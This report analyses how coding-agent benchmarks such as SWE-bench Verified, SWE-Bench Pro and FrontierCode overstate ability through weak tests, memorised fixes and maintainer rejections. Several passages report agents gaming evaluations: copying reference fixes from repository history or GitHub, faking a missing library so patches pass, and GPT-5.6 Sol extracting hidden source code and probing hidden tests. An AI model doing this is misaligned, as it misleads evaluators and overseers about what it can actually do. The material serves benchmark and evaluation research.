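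A project's own tests also have gaps, so Wang and colleagues compared the patches directly with the human fixes. Their tool, PatchDiff, identifies functions that the changes affect and has a language model write tests that pass with one patch and fail with the other. It runs each test 20 times with each patch to rule out chance failures. With PatchDiff, they found that 29.6% of the patches behaved differently from the human fixes.

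One of them was for a bug in SymPy's `Point2D`, which creates a point on a plane and should reject imaginary coordinates. When a user switched off automatic evaluation, SymPy also rejected ordinary points such as (1, 2). The human developer corrected the check so that it recognised real numbers again. One AI system made SymPy skip the check whenever evaluation was off. Ordinary points then worked and the benchmark's tests passed, but SymPy also accepted points with an imaginary coordinate.

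A patch that behaves differently can still be correct, however. Wang and colleagues examined 77 of the differing patches by hand and judged 22 to be certainly wrong and 4 correct. They could not decide on the other 51 because the issue did not specify what the program should do. From the 22, they estimated that 11% of all passing patches are wrong, which inflates the resolve rate by about 6 percentage points. Including the undecided patches in the calculation would raise the share to about 31%. Most of the uncertainty is therefore about what the issue required, and more tests would not remove it.

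*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) obtained a larger estimate by adding stronger tests to Verified. A language model first writes tests for lines near the fix that existing tests don't reach. It then alters the gold patch to produce wrong versions that still pass, and writes tests to catch them. The new tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of the 11,041 passing patches from the 30 highest-ranked systems. The leading system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

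The losses were uneven enough to drop the first-place system to fifth. The top five systems had been within 2.4 points of one another, and each lost between 12.0 and 16.6 points.

The size of the effect depends on how strictly one reads the issues. In one of the Django tasks, the developers wanted to change how Django passes a password to the PostgreSQL database program. The gold patch converts the password to text, and 25 AI patches did not:

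```
env['PGPASSWORD'] = str(passwd)   # gold patch
env['PGPASSWORD'] = passwd        # AI patch that passed
```

The AI version fails if someone has set a password as a number, but otherwise the two lines behave identically. Yu and colleagues count the AI version as wrong. Their summary of the issue does not mention numeric passwords, so one could argue that their new test requires something that was not in the task description.

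The researchers checked for this problem by hand and found new tests tied too closely to the gold patch in 53 of the 500 tasks. They corrected these tests before calculating the main results. Leaving out the 53 tasks reduces the share of rejected patches to 15%. They also examined 100 rejected patches and classified 47 as logic errors and 35 as incomplete fixes, which suggests that most of the rejected patches failed on more than unusual inputs.

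Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe to Generate*, altered the gold patches to see whether the tests would detect the changes. They applied 32 types of small automatic change, such as reversing a condition, and had GPT-5-mini write ten plausible but wrong versions of each fix. For 385 of the 500 tasks in Verified, or 77%, at least one altered version passed all the tests. Nearly all of the passing versions came from GPT-5-mini, and the automatic changes passed in only 50 tasks.

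The 77% is the share of test suites with some kind of gap, but AI systems do not necessarily submit wrong solutions that those gaps let through. To check whether they do, Li and colleagues wrote 1,014 additional tests for 211 tasks. Each test had to pass on the gold patch, fail on an altered version, and still pass on the gold patch after harmless rewriting, such as new variable names. With these tests added, the resolve rates of ten leading systems fell by 4.2 to 9.0%.

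One of the patches they caught was for Django's `escape` function, which makes text safe to display on a web page. The task was to change the format of its output. Another function, `urlize`, reads that output to turn web addresses into links, so the human developer updated both. An AI system updated only `escape`, and the original tests did not check `urlize`.

The results for Verified vary with the method:

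| Study | Method | Passing patches found wrong | Fall in resolve rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | All of the project's own tests | 7.8% | 4.5 points |
| Wang and colleagues | Comparison with the gold patch, then manual judgement | 11% (estimate) | 6.4 points |
| Yu and colleagues | Generated tests | 19.8% | 14.6 points |
| Li and colleagues | Generated tests, with checks against harmless rewriting | Not reported | 4.2 to 9.0% |

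The studies used different systems, so method alone does not explain the gaps between their results. Li and colleagues also cite Wang's 29.6% as the share of wrong patches, although it is the share that behaved differently. The results suggest that at least a tenth of passing patches on Verified were wrong, and that any higher figure depends on judgements about behaviour the issues did not specify.

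Pro's tasks are longer and harder than Verified's, but its tests are evidently no more thorough. Yu and colleagues strengthened the tests for 150 of Pro's public tasks, chosen from those that at least one system had passed. Resolve rates fell by an average of 16.5 points, compared with 14.6 on Verified.

### How a score can exceed the ceiling

OpenAI reports that the best score on Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The new score is above 70%, which might seem to be the maximum possible if about 30% of the tasks are broken.

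Part of the answer is that not every fault prevents a pass. Low-coverage tests make passing easier, so those tasks do not lower the maximum score. The engineers' 249 broken tasks include about 69 that they labelled mainly as low-coverage, which leaves 180 with faults that can block a correct patch. For the review by agents, the corresponding figures are 200, 30 and 170. If no system could pass a blocked task, the highest possible score would be:

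ceiling = (731 − 180)/731 = 75.4%, or (731 − 170)/731 = 76.7%

A score of 80.3% means 587 resolved tasks, which is still 26 to 36 more than these ceilings allow. Some supposedly blocked tasks must therefore have been passable. How many the system passed depends on its success with the others. If f is the share of blocked tasks, q the pass rate on them and s the pass rate on the rest, then:

score = (1 − f) × s + f × q

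| Review | Blocked tasks | Passed if the system resolves all the others | Passed if it resolves 90% of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents and researcher | 170 | 26 (15%) | 82 (48%) |
| Engineers | 180 | 36 (20%) | 91 (51%) |

The same thing happened on Verified. If all 82 tasks that OpenAI found faulty were impossible, no system could score above 83.6%. Claude Opus 5 scored 97.0%, so it passed at least 67 of them. OpenAI had noticed earlier that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks its reviewers considered almost impossible.

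A correct patch for a blocked task is therefore unlikely to pass, but it still can. A model may guess the name `get_annotation`, or write a more general solution that happens to satisfy unstated requirements. It may also reproduce the gold patch from its training data or find it in the project's history. Guessed and memorized solutions produce the same test result, so a score above the ceiling doesn't show which kind the system used.

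A sizeable part of the rise on Pro from 23.3% to 80.3% may reflect larger budgets. Deng and colleagues measured the 23.3% with a spending limit of $2 per task. GPT-5 at high reasoning effort scored 25.9% under that limit and 41.8% in their main results, which had no such limit.

A more informative score would cover only the tasks without known faults. Outsiders cannot calculate it from OpenAI's audits because OpenAI published its conclusions but not its labels for individual tasks, as Ganhotra (2026) notes in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*. He proposes that every leaderboard publish its audit results and a second score on any cleaner subset. On Pro, excluding the tasks that the engineers labeled as faulty would leave 482, enough for a standard error of about 2 points, although their tests could still accept wrong patches.

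## How much of a score comes from memory or shortcuts?

A system can pass a task without working out the solution. The model may have seen the human fix during training, which researchers call contamination. The issue text may already contain the fix, or the system may find it while working, in the test container or on the internet. Test results don't distinguish these cases from a fix the system worked out itself, and each case needs a different remedy. For instance, cutting off internet access doesn't affect what a model memorized during training.

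### What models remember of SWE-bench Verified

During its February 2026 review of Verified, OpenAI looked for contamination by having GPT-5 question three other models, GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, about every task. GPT-5 had the task's identifier, description, gold patch and tests, and 15 turns to draw information about the task from the other model. It could vary its instructions and questions, and write the opening words of the other model's answer. After each turn, a judge model graded how much new task-specific information had appeared, from "none" to "strong". In strong cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much itself.

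For some tasks, including the Django username bug, each of the three models could reproduce the gold patch or exact details of the task description. Gemini 3 Flash received only the identifier `django__django-11099` and a request for the task's text and the patch. It named the right file and both validator classes, and gave the change from `$` to `\Z` with the correct line numbers.

GPT-5.2 recalled the fix for `django-11451`, which stops Django's login code from querying the database when there is no username. OpenAI describes its answer as the exact gold patch. The two added lines are the same, but GPT-5.2 placed them earlier in the function, before the step that looks for the username under another name. That placement could reject valid logins on sites that pass in an email address instead of a username. So a model can reproduce the wording of a fix from memory and still submit a patch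 that fails.

The task `django-14725` shows more directly how memory can help. Its tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue text does not explicitly ask for. A programmer with only the issue and the old code would have had little reason to choose that name. GPT-5.2 wrote that such a parameter was "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2" and that hidden tests would check the new behaviour. Django did introduce it in version 4.1, and OpenAI concluded that the model had information from the release notes.

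The probe shows that models were exposed to the tasks, but not how many points this adds to their scores. GPT-5 had the answers and 15 turns to coax them out of each model, whereas a benchmark run only asks the model for a fix. A model may also be able to solve a task it remembers without relying on that memory. OpenAI reports that models that had seen a problem were more likely to solve it, because they knew details missing from the description, but it did not publish how much more likely. The same probe found fewer and milder cases of exposure on SWE-Bench Pro, where no model reproduced a complete gold patch word for word.

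### How many points memory may add

*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) first tested what models could recall without seeing any code. Human experts revealed each issue in Verified to the model piece by piece and checked whether it mentioned details it had not been given. Every model showed clear signs of exposure on more than 65% of the tasks and recalled parts of the patch or tests on more than 18%.

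The larger figure includes cases where a model only named the faulty file or function. This is weaker evidence of memorization, because someone who knows Django well could guess that a username rule is in `validators.py` without having seen the fix. Comparing the result with performance on issues from outside the benchmark helps to separate memorization from general knowledge of the project. Liang and colleagues made this comparison, and *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) reports that models such as o3-mini performed worse on the outside issues.

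Chen and colleagues then disguised the repositories. A translation program between the agent and the code replaced the project's own names with others, so that Django's `QuerySet` might appear as `LedgerSuite`. They also reworded the issues, reordered functions and rewrote code near the fault without changing what it did. All four models resolved fewer tasks:

| Model | Original repositories | Disguised repositories | Fall |
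|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 6.0 points |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 8.4 points |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11.2 points |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | 14.4 points |

Gemini's score fell the most, partly because its run covered only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of exposure. In the other three models, new names caused most of the drop, lowering scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points on their own, while rewording the issue lowered them by at most 2 points. The agents also had to search more. On one Django task, an agent needed 217 actions instead of 37 to reach the same patch.

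These losses may reflect more than memorised fixes. Knowing how Django is organised is useful to human developers too, and a name like `LedgerSuite` might confuse anyone. To check whether the disguise simply made tasks harder, Chen and colleagues applied it to 110 issues written after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The model resolved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the disguise. But if the disguise had reduced its passes by the same proportion as on Verified, it would have resolved only four or five fewer, a difference that could easily be missed in a sample this small.

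Another approach is to compare scores on old and new tasks. In *SWE-rebench*, Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025) tested seven open models on Verified and on issues from March and April 2025. All seven did worse on the new issues. DeepSeek-V3's March 2025 version, for example, fell from 39.7% to 21.3%. But human annotators had screened Verified for clear and fair tasks, while SWE-rebench relied on automatic checks, so some of the gap is due to differences between the tasks.

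Two versions of the same model allow a fairer comparison, because any difference in difficulty affects both:

| DeepSeek-V3 version | Verified | Issues from January 2025 | Issues from March–April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 35.2% | 19.1% | 21.9% |
| March 2025 | 39.7% | 21.7% | 21.3% |
| Change | +4.5 points | +2.6 points | −0.6 points |

The newer version improved most on the tasks that had been public longest and did not improve on the newest ones. Contamination would produce this pattern, but so would training that made the model better at tasks like Verified's without exposing it to the answers. The two changes on new issues are also small enough to be chance. Overall, the evidence makes an effect of several points on Verified plausible for the models in these experiments, but no one has isolated how much of it comes from remembering solutions.

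### Solutions in the issue text

People who file issues sometimes include the solution. Grosse's report on Django's usernames included a working pattern. In *SWE-Bench+*, Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024) describe a similar case in SymPy, where a user asked for a way to reverse an ordered set and included the code. They examined 251 patches that SWE-agent produced with GPT-4 and, as *What's in a Benchmark?* reports, found the complete solution in the issue description in 32.67% of cases.

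This share may be too high for the usual set-up, because Aleithan and colleagues also counted solutions in the comments below an issue. They assumed that models receive these comments, but the username task contains only the original report. Maintainers also copy suggested fixes as a normal part of their work, and they still have to find where each fix belongs and check that it is right. Tasks that include a suggested fix are therefore realistic, but they are poor evidence that a model can diagnose a fault by itself.

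Some of SWE-Bench Pro's longer descriptions also gave away the solution. One description for the email program Tutanota specified which error-handling block to change in which function. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Scale AI's revision of the benchmark, engineers replaced this with a statement of how the program should behave. They treated solution leakage as the main fault in 22 of the 731 public tasks, repairing 18 and discarding 4. They also rejected 26 other warnings of leakage, which suggests that it is hard to distinguish a specification from a solution.

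### Solutions in the project's history

The containers for SWE-bench tasks originally kept the commits made after the issue, including the human fix, so an agent could find that fix and copy it. Users reported the problem in SWE-bench in 2025 and later in SWE-bench Pro.

*Maco-RL* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, describes a model that did this on a Django task from Verified and then checked that the copied fix worked. In other environments, the model recovered missing code from an installed copy or a second source folder. Some of this happened during training, which could reinforce the habit because passing the tests earned a reward. The researchers removed the history and the spare copies.

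Other evaluators made similar repairs. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, gave each Pro container a new history with a single starting entry and blocked access to GitHub. Its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* warns that the official containers may still allow copying and that more capable models may find other ways around the fixes. The AI developer Poolside found that all four agent benchmarks it used were vulnerable through either the history or web searches. According to its *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), it removed the history from its own copies and sent the changes to the benchmarks' maintainers.

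*SWE-Bench Pro V2* gives some idea of how much copying can matter. One frontier model copied the reference solution from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it passed. With GitHub blocked, it still passed 237 of them. If c is the share of all tasks passed by copying, and q is the share of those that the system can also solve honestly, copying adds:

c × (1 − q) = (351/731) × (1 − 237/351) = 15.6 percentage points

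Some of the 114 lost passes may be due to ordinary variation between runs. A separate revision, SWE-Bench Pro Verified, shows a larger effect. With the leaks blocked, 186 of one model's passes became failures, and only 15 tasks went from failing to passing. But models differ widely. When Claude Opus 5 had internet access, it downloaded the task's own repository in only 25 of 642 runs, and it resolved 99.4% of the revised tasks without internet access. Copying therefore can't explain that score, but memory still could, because the fixes are older than the model.

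Scale AI removed the fixes from the history and now lets agents connect only to the model. It also grades each patch in a fresh container. Some agents that could not download a library had made a fake version of it, so their patches passed in their own container but not in a clean one.

Artificial Analysis dropped Pro because of such copying, The Decoder reports. According to its *Coding Agent Index Methodology*, the firm lets agents use the internet on FrontierCode, a benchmark it added in October, but gives an attempt zero if the checks find that the agent looked up the original solution. On its terminal tasks, it accepts ordinary reading of documentation and even a failed search for the answer, provided that the agent then works it out.

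This approach depends on a person or another model judging each run correctly. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) distinguishes deliberate copying from passes that result from a weak check. One agent fetched the original version of the test file it was supposed to write. Another put its tests in the wrong file and still passed, which was a grading fault and not evidence of cheating.

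### An estimate that depends on how cheating is scored

Removing suspicious runs, or counting them as failures, can also change a result greatly. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, saw this in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Its main measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that a model completes 50% of the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

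METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher detected rate than any public model METR had tested in the same harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others it used intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. The estimate of its time horizon depends on how METR treats these attempts:

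| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure |

Counting every cheating attempt as a failure assumes that the model could not have solved any of those tasks honestly (q = 0 in the formula above), while counting them all as successes assumes that it could have solved every one (q = 1). On Pro, the model that copied 351 solutions could solve about two thirds of those tasks without copying, but METR has no such figure for GPT-5.6 Sol. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several long tasks, the kind that determine a long time horizon.

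METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmark results from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that the model was not far beyond the state of the art. It also notes that the wording of the prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

### Tasks newer than the model

Using issues written after a model's release largely rules out memorised fixes. Badertdinov and colleagues built SWE-rebench to supply such issues continuously. Their program started with about 450,000 pull requests, used a language model to work out how to install each project, and produced 21,336 tasks from 3,468 repositories. The first benchmark used 294 of these tasks. The leaderboard marks a result as potentially contaminated if any of the issues are older than the model. SWE-bench-Live also collects new issues continuously.

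The main drawback is lower task quality. Checking thousands of tasks by hand would be too slow, so Badertdinov and colleagues trained a model on the human judgements from Verified. In 413 validation cases, the model was right about whether the tests were fair 67% of the time and about whether the issue was clear 79% of the time. Giving the same answer about clarity every time would have been right in 80% of cases. The first version also covered only Python. Because new tasks do not stay new, the benchmark has to keep changing, which makes scores from different months harder to compare.

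### Copyleft and private code

Scale AI chose open-source projects with copyleft licences for Pro. These licences require anyone who distributes a modified version of the code to release it on the same terms, which might discourage companies from training on it. The code is still public, though, so models can still be trained on it. The licences may partly explain why OpenAI found less contamination on Pro, but Pro's tasks had also been public for a much shorter time.

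The 276 tasks from start-ups' private code offer stronger protection against memorization. But outsiders can't inspect them, whereas public access let reviewers find many faulty tests in the rest of Pro. The code also doesn't stay fully private, because testing a model on its developer's servers means sending the code there.

### Newly written tasks

Datacurve's DeepSWE doesn't use existing fixes. Epoch AI notes that its solutions were never submitted to the projects, so there is no official fix to remember or to find in the history. Most of its 91 repositories supply only one task, which also limits the advantage of knowing a particular project well.

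Geeky Gadgets, a technology news site, reports that DeepSWE's checking programs accept wrong solutions in 0.3% of cases and reject correct ones in 1.1%. The site does not identify who measured these rates, but they probably come from Datacurve, which has a commercial interest in them. Rates this low also need a large sample to confirm. If 1,000 hand-checked solutions contained three errors, the true rate could still be from under 0.1% to about 0.9%.

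Writing tasks by hand also keeps the benchmark small. For a system that resolves 70% of tasks, the standard error is 4.3 points on its 113 tasks, compared with 2.0 points on Verified's 500. The protection from contamination may not last, because Stanford AIMS Lab's *DeepSWE* lists the benchmark under an open licence and future models may train on it.

Artificial Analysis used DeepSWE for about four months before replacing it with FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. The current version has 132 private tasks. Keeping them private keeps them out of training data for longer, but outsiders have to take the word of Cognition and Artificial Analysis that the tests are fair.

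## Would maintainers merge the patches that pass?

Maintainers check that a patch works, that its code is readable and follows the project's conventions, and that it leaves unrelated code alone. SWE-bench's tests check only the first of these, so its resolve rate may overstate how many patches a project would accept.

### How METR set up the review

For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four active maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches for tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Two maintainers work on scikit-learn, one on Sphinx and one on pytest, a tool for running Python tests. The patches came from Epoch AI's runs of five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

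METR uploaded the patches to private copies of the projects, restored to their state at the time of the issue. The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, as they would any other pull request, and either accepted each one or requested changes. They also gave their main reason for a rejection and estimated how close the patch was to being mergeable. METR mixed in 47 of the original human patches and did not tell the maintainers who had written each patch.

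The review differed from a normal one in two ways. The projects' automatic checks could not run on the old code, so METR told the maintainers that the patches had passed tests. METR also asked them to overlook missing tests, because nobody had told the agents to write any, and this request favours the AI patches.

METR counted every patch that failed SWE-bench's tests as one that maintainers would reject. To check this assumption, maintainers reviewed 31 failing patches for 27 issues and found that the tests had failed valid work on one issue. Correcting for this rate barely changed the results. But with only 27 issues, the true share of issues where tests fail valid work could be almost a fifth, and OpenAI's audit found faulty tests in about 16% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

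### Scaling by the human acceptance rate

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, although the projects had merged all of them. They rated these patches as 90% of the way to mergeable on average, so many of the rejections probably concerned details on which maintainers differ. METR therefore treats 68% as the score of a fully acceptable set of patches:

scaled acceptance = share of tasks with an accepted patch / 0.68

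METR reports that the maintainers' acceptance rate was 34.9 percentage points below the automated score before scaling and 24.2 points below it after. These gaps imply that, on average, about 58% of the AI patches passed the tests and maintainers accepted about 23%. Scaling raises the 23% to 23/0.68 = 34%, which is 24 points below 58%. The automated score needs no scaling because all the human patches pass the tests.

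METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the passing AI patches, even after this adjustment. The averages above put that share slightly lower, at about four in ten.

Dividing by 0.68 assumes that maintainers reject good AI patches as often as good human ones. The 68% is also uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches, and METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. A standard 95% confidence interval for it is about 55 to 81%, which would put the gap between 16 and 30 points. The maintainers may have recognised some human patches as code already in their projects. If that made them more lenient, the 68% is too high and the real gap is smaller.

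### Why maintainers turned patches down

METR sorted most of the rejections into three groups. Some patches had poor code quality, for example because they were wordy or ignored the project's standards. Others fixed the issue but broke other code. A third group passed the tests without properly fixing the issue.

The reasons for rejection varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing patches that did not work. Claude Opus 4 had only slightly more accepted patches than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but more of its rejected patches failed only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in code quality, while GPT-5's code quality was well below that of the Anthropic models.

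METR also applied a more lenient standard, counting every passing patch that maintainers rated as more than 80% of the way to mergeable. The scaled scores were still only about half the automated ones. About 85% of the human patches met this standard.

Acceptance also rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automated score, but the standard error was 5.5 points. The difference shrinks to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1, when only the leading model of each period is counted. These estimates are too imprecise to establish whether the gap is growing.

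### From 50 minutes to 8

METR also converted both sets of results into 50% time horizons. To find the task length, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time, METR fits a curve to the model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b log t))

Here t is the human time for a task, and a and b are numbers chosen to fit the results. The probability is one half when a = b log t, so the time horizon is e^(a/b). SWE-bench's annotators had estimated task lengths only as ranges, so METR used the geometric mean of each range. A task estimated at 15 minutes to an hour counts as √(15 × 60) = 30 minutes.

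| Model | Horizon by automated tests | Horizon by maintainers' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

The horizons fall much more steeply than the scores. This is probably because most tasks in Verified take under an hour, and in that range success depends only weakly on how long the task takes. The fitted curve is therefore fairly flat, so lowering it a little moves the 50% point a long way. METR considers the large drop robust but the individual estimates less stable, since some lie outside the range of the data. These estimates also can't be compared with the 11.3 hours METR estimated for GPT-5.6 Sol, which came from a different set of tasks.

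GPT-5 has the second-longest horizon when measured by the tests but ties for the shortest when measured by the maintainers' decisions. A ranking based on tests may therefore differ from one based on what maintainers would accept.

### How far the result applies

The study covers 95 of Verified's 500 tasks, from three of its 12 projects. None are from Django, which supplies almost half the set. The models' automated scores on these tasks were close to their scores on the full set, so the tasks were not unusually hard. But the scaled gap varied by project: 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so their gaps could reflect either a strict reviewer or a strict project. Finding a gap in all three projects is good evidence that other projects have one too, but its size could be quite different.

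The newest model in METR's study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025. Claude Opus 5 has since passed 97% of Verified, but no one can infer from METR's data how many of those patches a maintainer would accept. Code quality was improving in the Anthropic models, so the old rejection rate could be too high for newer ones.

The agents also had only one attempt, whereas a human developer usually revises a pull request after review, so METR's result is about first submissions. METR does not claim that the agents could not write acceptable code, and it expects that better prompts could fix many of the quality problems. Revision might raise the acceptance rate considerably, but it would take more of the maintainers' time.

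Even with these limits, METR's study weakens one argument for dropping human review. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that coding agents can replace human reviewers, and cites SWE-bench results, including scores above 70% on Verified, as the most direct evidence of the agents' ability. But those scores measure only whether patches pass tests, and the maintainers in the study found faults in many patches that had passed the same tests.

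### FrontierCode

METR's method needs new human reviews for every model. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes Cognition's attempt to write down the maintainers' judgement once, in a rubric (a list of grading criteria) that a program can apply to any patch. More than 20 open-source developers built the first version's 150 tasks from projects they maintain.

Each criterion is either a blocker, which would stop a maintainer from merging the patch, or a lesser point such as readability. The score for a task is:

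score = 0 if the patch fails any blocker; otherwise Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

where cⱼ is 1 if the patch meets criterion j and 0 if it does not, and wⱼ is the weight of that criterion. The grading combines several methods:

- Hidden tests check the program's behaviour. On complex tasks, a language model first adapts them to the patch, so that a different function name does not cause a failure.
- The grader runs the agent's own tests on the old code, where they should fail. A test that passes there has not captured the problem.
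- Automatic limits restrict which files a patch may change and how large it may be.
- A language model reads the patch and grades qualities such as readability.

One task asks for a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, that prints every warning in a C++ program. For warnings of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function only for the first line and sent the others directly to the error output:

```
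LOG_WARNING() << "first line\n";
std::cerr << "second line\n";
```

Users see the same text either way. But if a developer later changed `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file, the remaining lines would not go to that file. The rubric treats this as a blocker, so the patch scores zero. Another maintainer might have considered it minor, since maintainers' judgments vary. METR's reviewers rejected a third of the patches that their own projects had merged.

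Claude Opus 4.8 led the first results with 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. GPT-5.5 came second on the hardest 50 with 6.3%. Claude Opus 4.8 had scored 88.6% on Verified. Stricter grading accounts for only part of the gap, because FrontierCode also uses different tasks and its descriptions are written to leave more for the agent to work out.

Cognition sells Devin and also trains its own models for software engineering, so it benefits commercially if customers believe that general models still write poor code. Lu and colleagues also say that FrontierCode makes 81% fewer grading errors, but they apply this figure to wrong acceptances in one place and to all errors in another. Outsiders can't check the figure against the tasks, which are private. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* takes its results from Cognition's leaderboard and labels the benchmark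 "Not enough info".

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) adds larger tasks and 43% more blockers. Some of these require thoroughness, such as fixing the same bug in a second place that the prompt does not mention. The best score, by Claude Opus 5.5, is 45.5%, compared with 54.6% on version 1.1. SWE-2, apparently Cognition's own model, fell from third to sixth of the eight models listed, so the revision did not favour it.

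In 80% of the new tasks, the reference solution differs from the pull request the project merged, partly because Cognition's checks found faults in the merged code. The benchmark therefore measures mergeability by an improved standard, which some code that maintainers accepted might not meet.

### Whether graders agree

A rubric is useful only if different graders apply it in the same way. Researchers often measure this with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

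κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of agreement and pₑ is the share expected by chance. κ is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In *ProjDevBench* (2026), which has agents build whole software projects, a language model agreed with the majority of human reviewers on 85.2% of decisions about whether a submission broke the task's rules. The reported κ of 0.71 implies that chance would produce about 49% agreement.

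Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas* uses rubrics for three kinds of work that SWE-bench does not score: answering questions about a codebase, writing tests, and refactoring (restructuring code without changing its behaviour). The best models met every criterion on about 30% of the question-answering tasks. The paper, *SWE Atlas* (2026), compares three judge models on 1,306 decisions about individual criteria.

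*LH-Bench* (2026) includes tasks where agents turn visual designs into working web interfaces. Its judges agreed less, even though they also came from three leading model families.

| Benchmark | Graders compared | κ |
|---|---|---|
| SWE Atlas | One model, repeated | 0.98 |
| SWE Atlas | Pairs of different models | 0.74 to 0.84 |
| ProjDevBench | Model and human majority | 0.71 |
| LH-Bench | Pairs of different models, expert-written rubric | 0.60 |
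| LH-Bench | Pairs of different models, model-written rubric | 0.46 |
| LH-Bench | Models and one human expert, individual runs | 0.06 to 0.08 |

Small differences between rows mean little, because the tasks differ and LH-Bench's figures for pairs of models use a version of κ that gives partial credit for near agreement. But agreement seems to be higher on narrow yes-or-no questions. Within LH-Bench, the models agreed most on whether the code built correctly (0.67) and least on how well the agent had organised its components (0.34). The question about organisation is closer to what a maintainer judges in a review.

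The near-zero agreement with the human expert is a reason not to rely on agreement between models. Models can share the same blind spots, and a model that repeats its own verdict may be repeating a mistake. But the comparison used only one expert, who chose between pairs of interfaces without seeing the models' scores.

Publishing the grading makes such problems easier to find. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026), which grades patches without running them, comes with its rubrics, the verdict on each criterion and a script for recalculating the results.

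### What a merge decision measures, and what it costs

When maintainers decide whether to merge a patch, they consider the work it will cause later for developers who have to read and change it. They can also catch faults that no test covers, although they, like the tests, do not check everything.

*Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined agents' pull requests that were meant to make software faster. Only one fix in nine included a performance test, and fixes with a test were not detectably more likely to be merged. Most of the tests that maintainers merged also passed on the old code, so they could not show that the fix had worked. Timing a program before and after a change is therefore better evidence of a speedup than a merge is.

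*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) cites an analysis of 33,000 pull requests by agents. The unmerged ones were larger and failed the projects' automatic checks more often, but social and organisational factors also led to rejections.

Collecting human judgement takes a lot of expert time. SWE-bench reuses tests that developers had already written, so scoring another model takes little beyond computing time. METR's method requires people who know the projects well to review each passing patch, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone produced 63. FrontierCode requires most of the human work before any model is graded. Its first version has 150 tasks that took 40 hours or more each, a total of at least 6,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work for one person. Cognition can then grade new models automatically, but the criteria stay fixed. METR expects that maintainers' standards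 may shift as agents write and review more of the code, in which case someone would have to revise the rubrics.

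## Why is an open benchmark of self-improvement work wanted, and what speaks against it?

SWE-bench, FrontierCode and METR's study of maintainers measure work on ordinary software. The most detailed figures on work that improves AI systems come from the companies that build them. OpenAI and Anthropic publish some of these figures but keep most of the underlying tasks, code and work records private. An open benchmark would let anyone run the same tasks and check the scoring. It could also help developers train models in the ability it measures.

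### OpenAI's pull requests and agent hours

OpenAI has built a benchmark like SWE-bench from its own employees' pull requests and described it in its system cards, the reports on safety and capabilities that accompany new models. These tasks are closer to self-improvement work than fixing a Django bug is, because the code belongs to a company that trains AI models. But outsiders see only the percentage of tasks solved, so they can't check the tasks for the overly strict tests and incomplete descriptions that OpenAI's reviewers found in SWE-Bench Pro.

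OpenAI's September post *Research acceleration* (2026) relies on records of daily work instead of set tasks. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours as a day. Before June, its agents ran for fewer hours in total than its people worked. The ratio measures activity, so an agent that spends a day on a dead end adds as much to it as one that spends a day finding a better training method.

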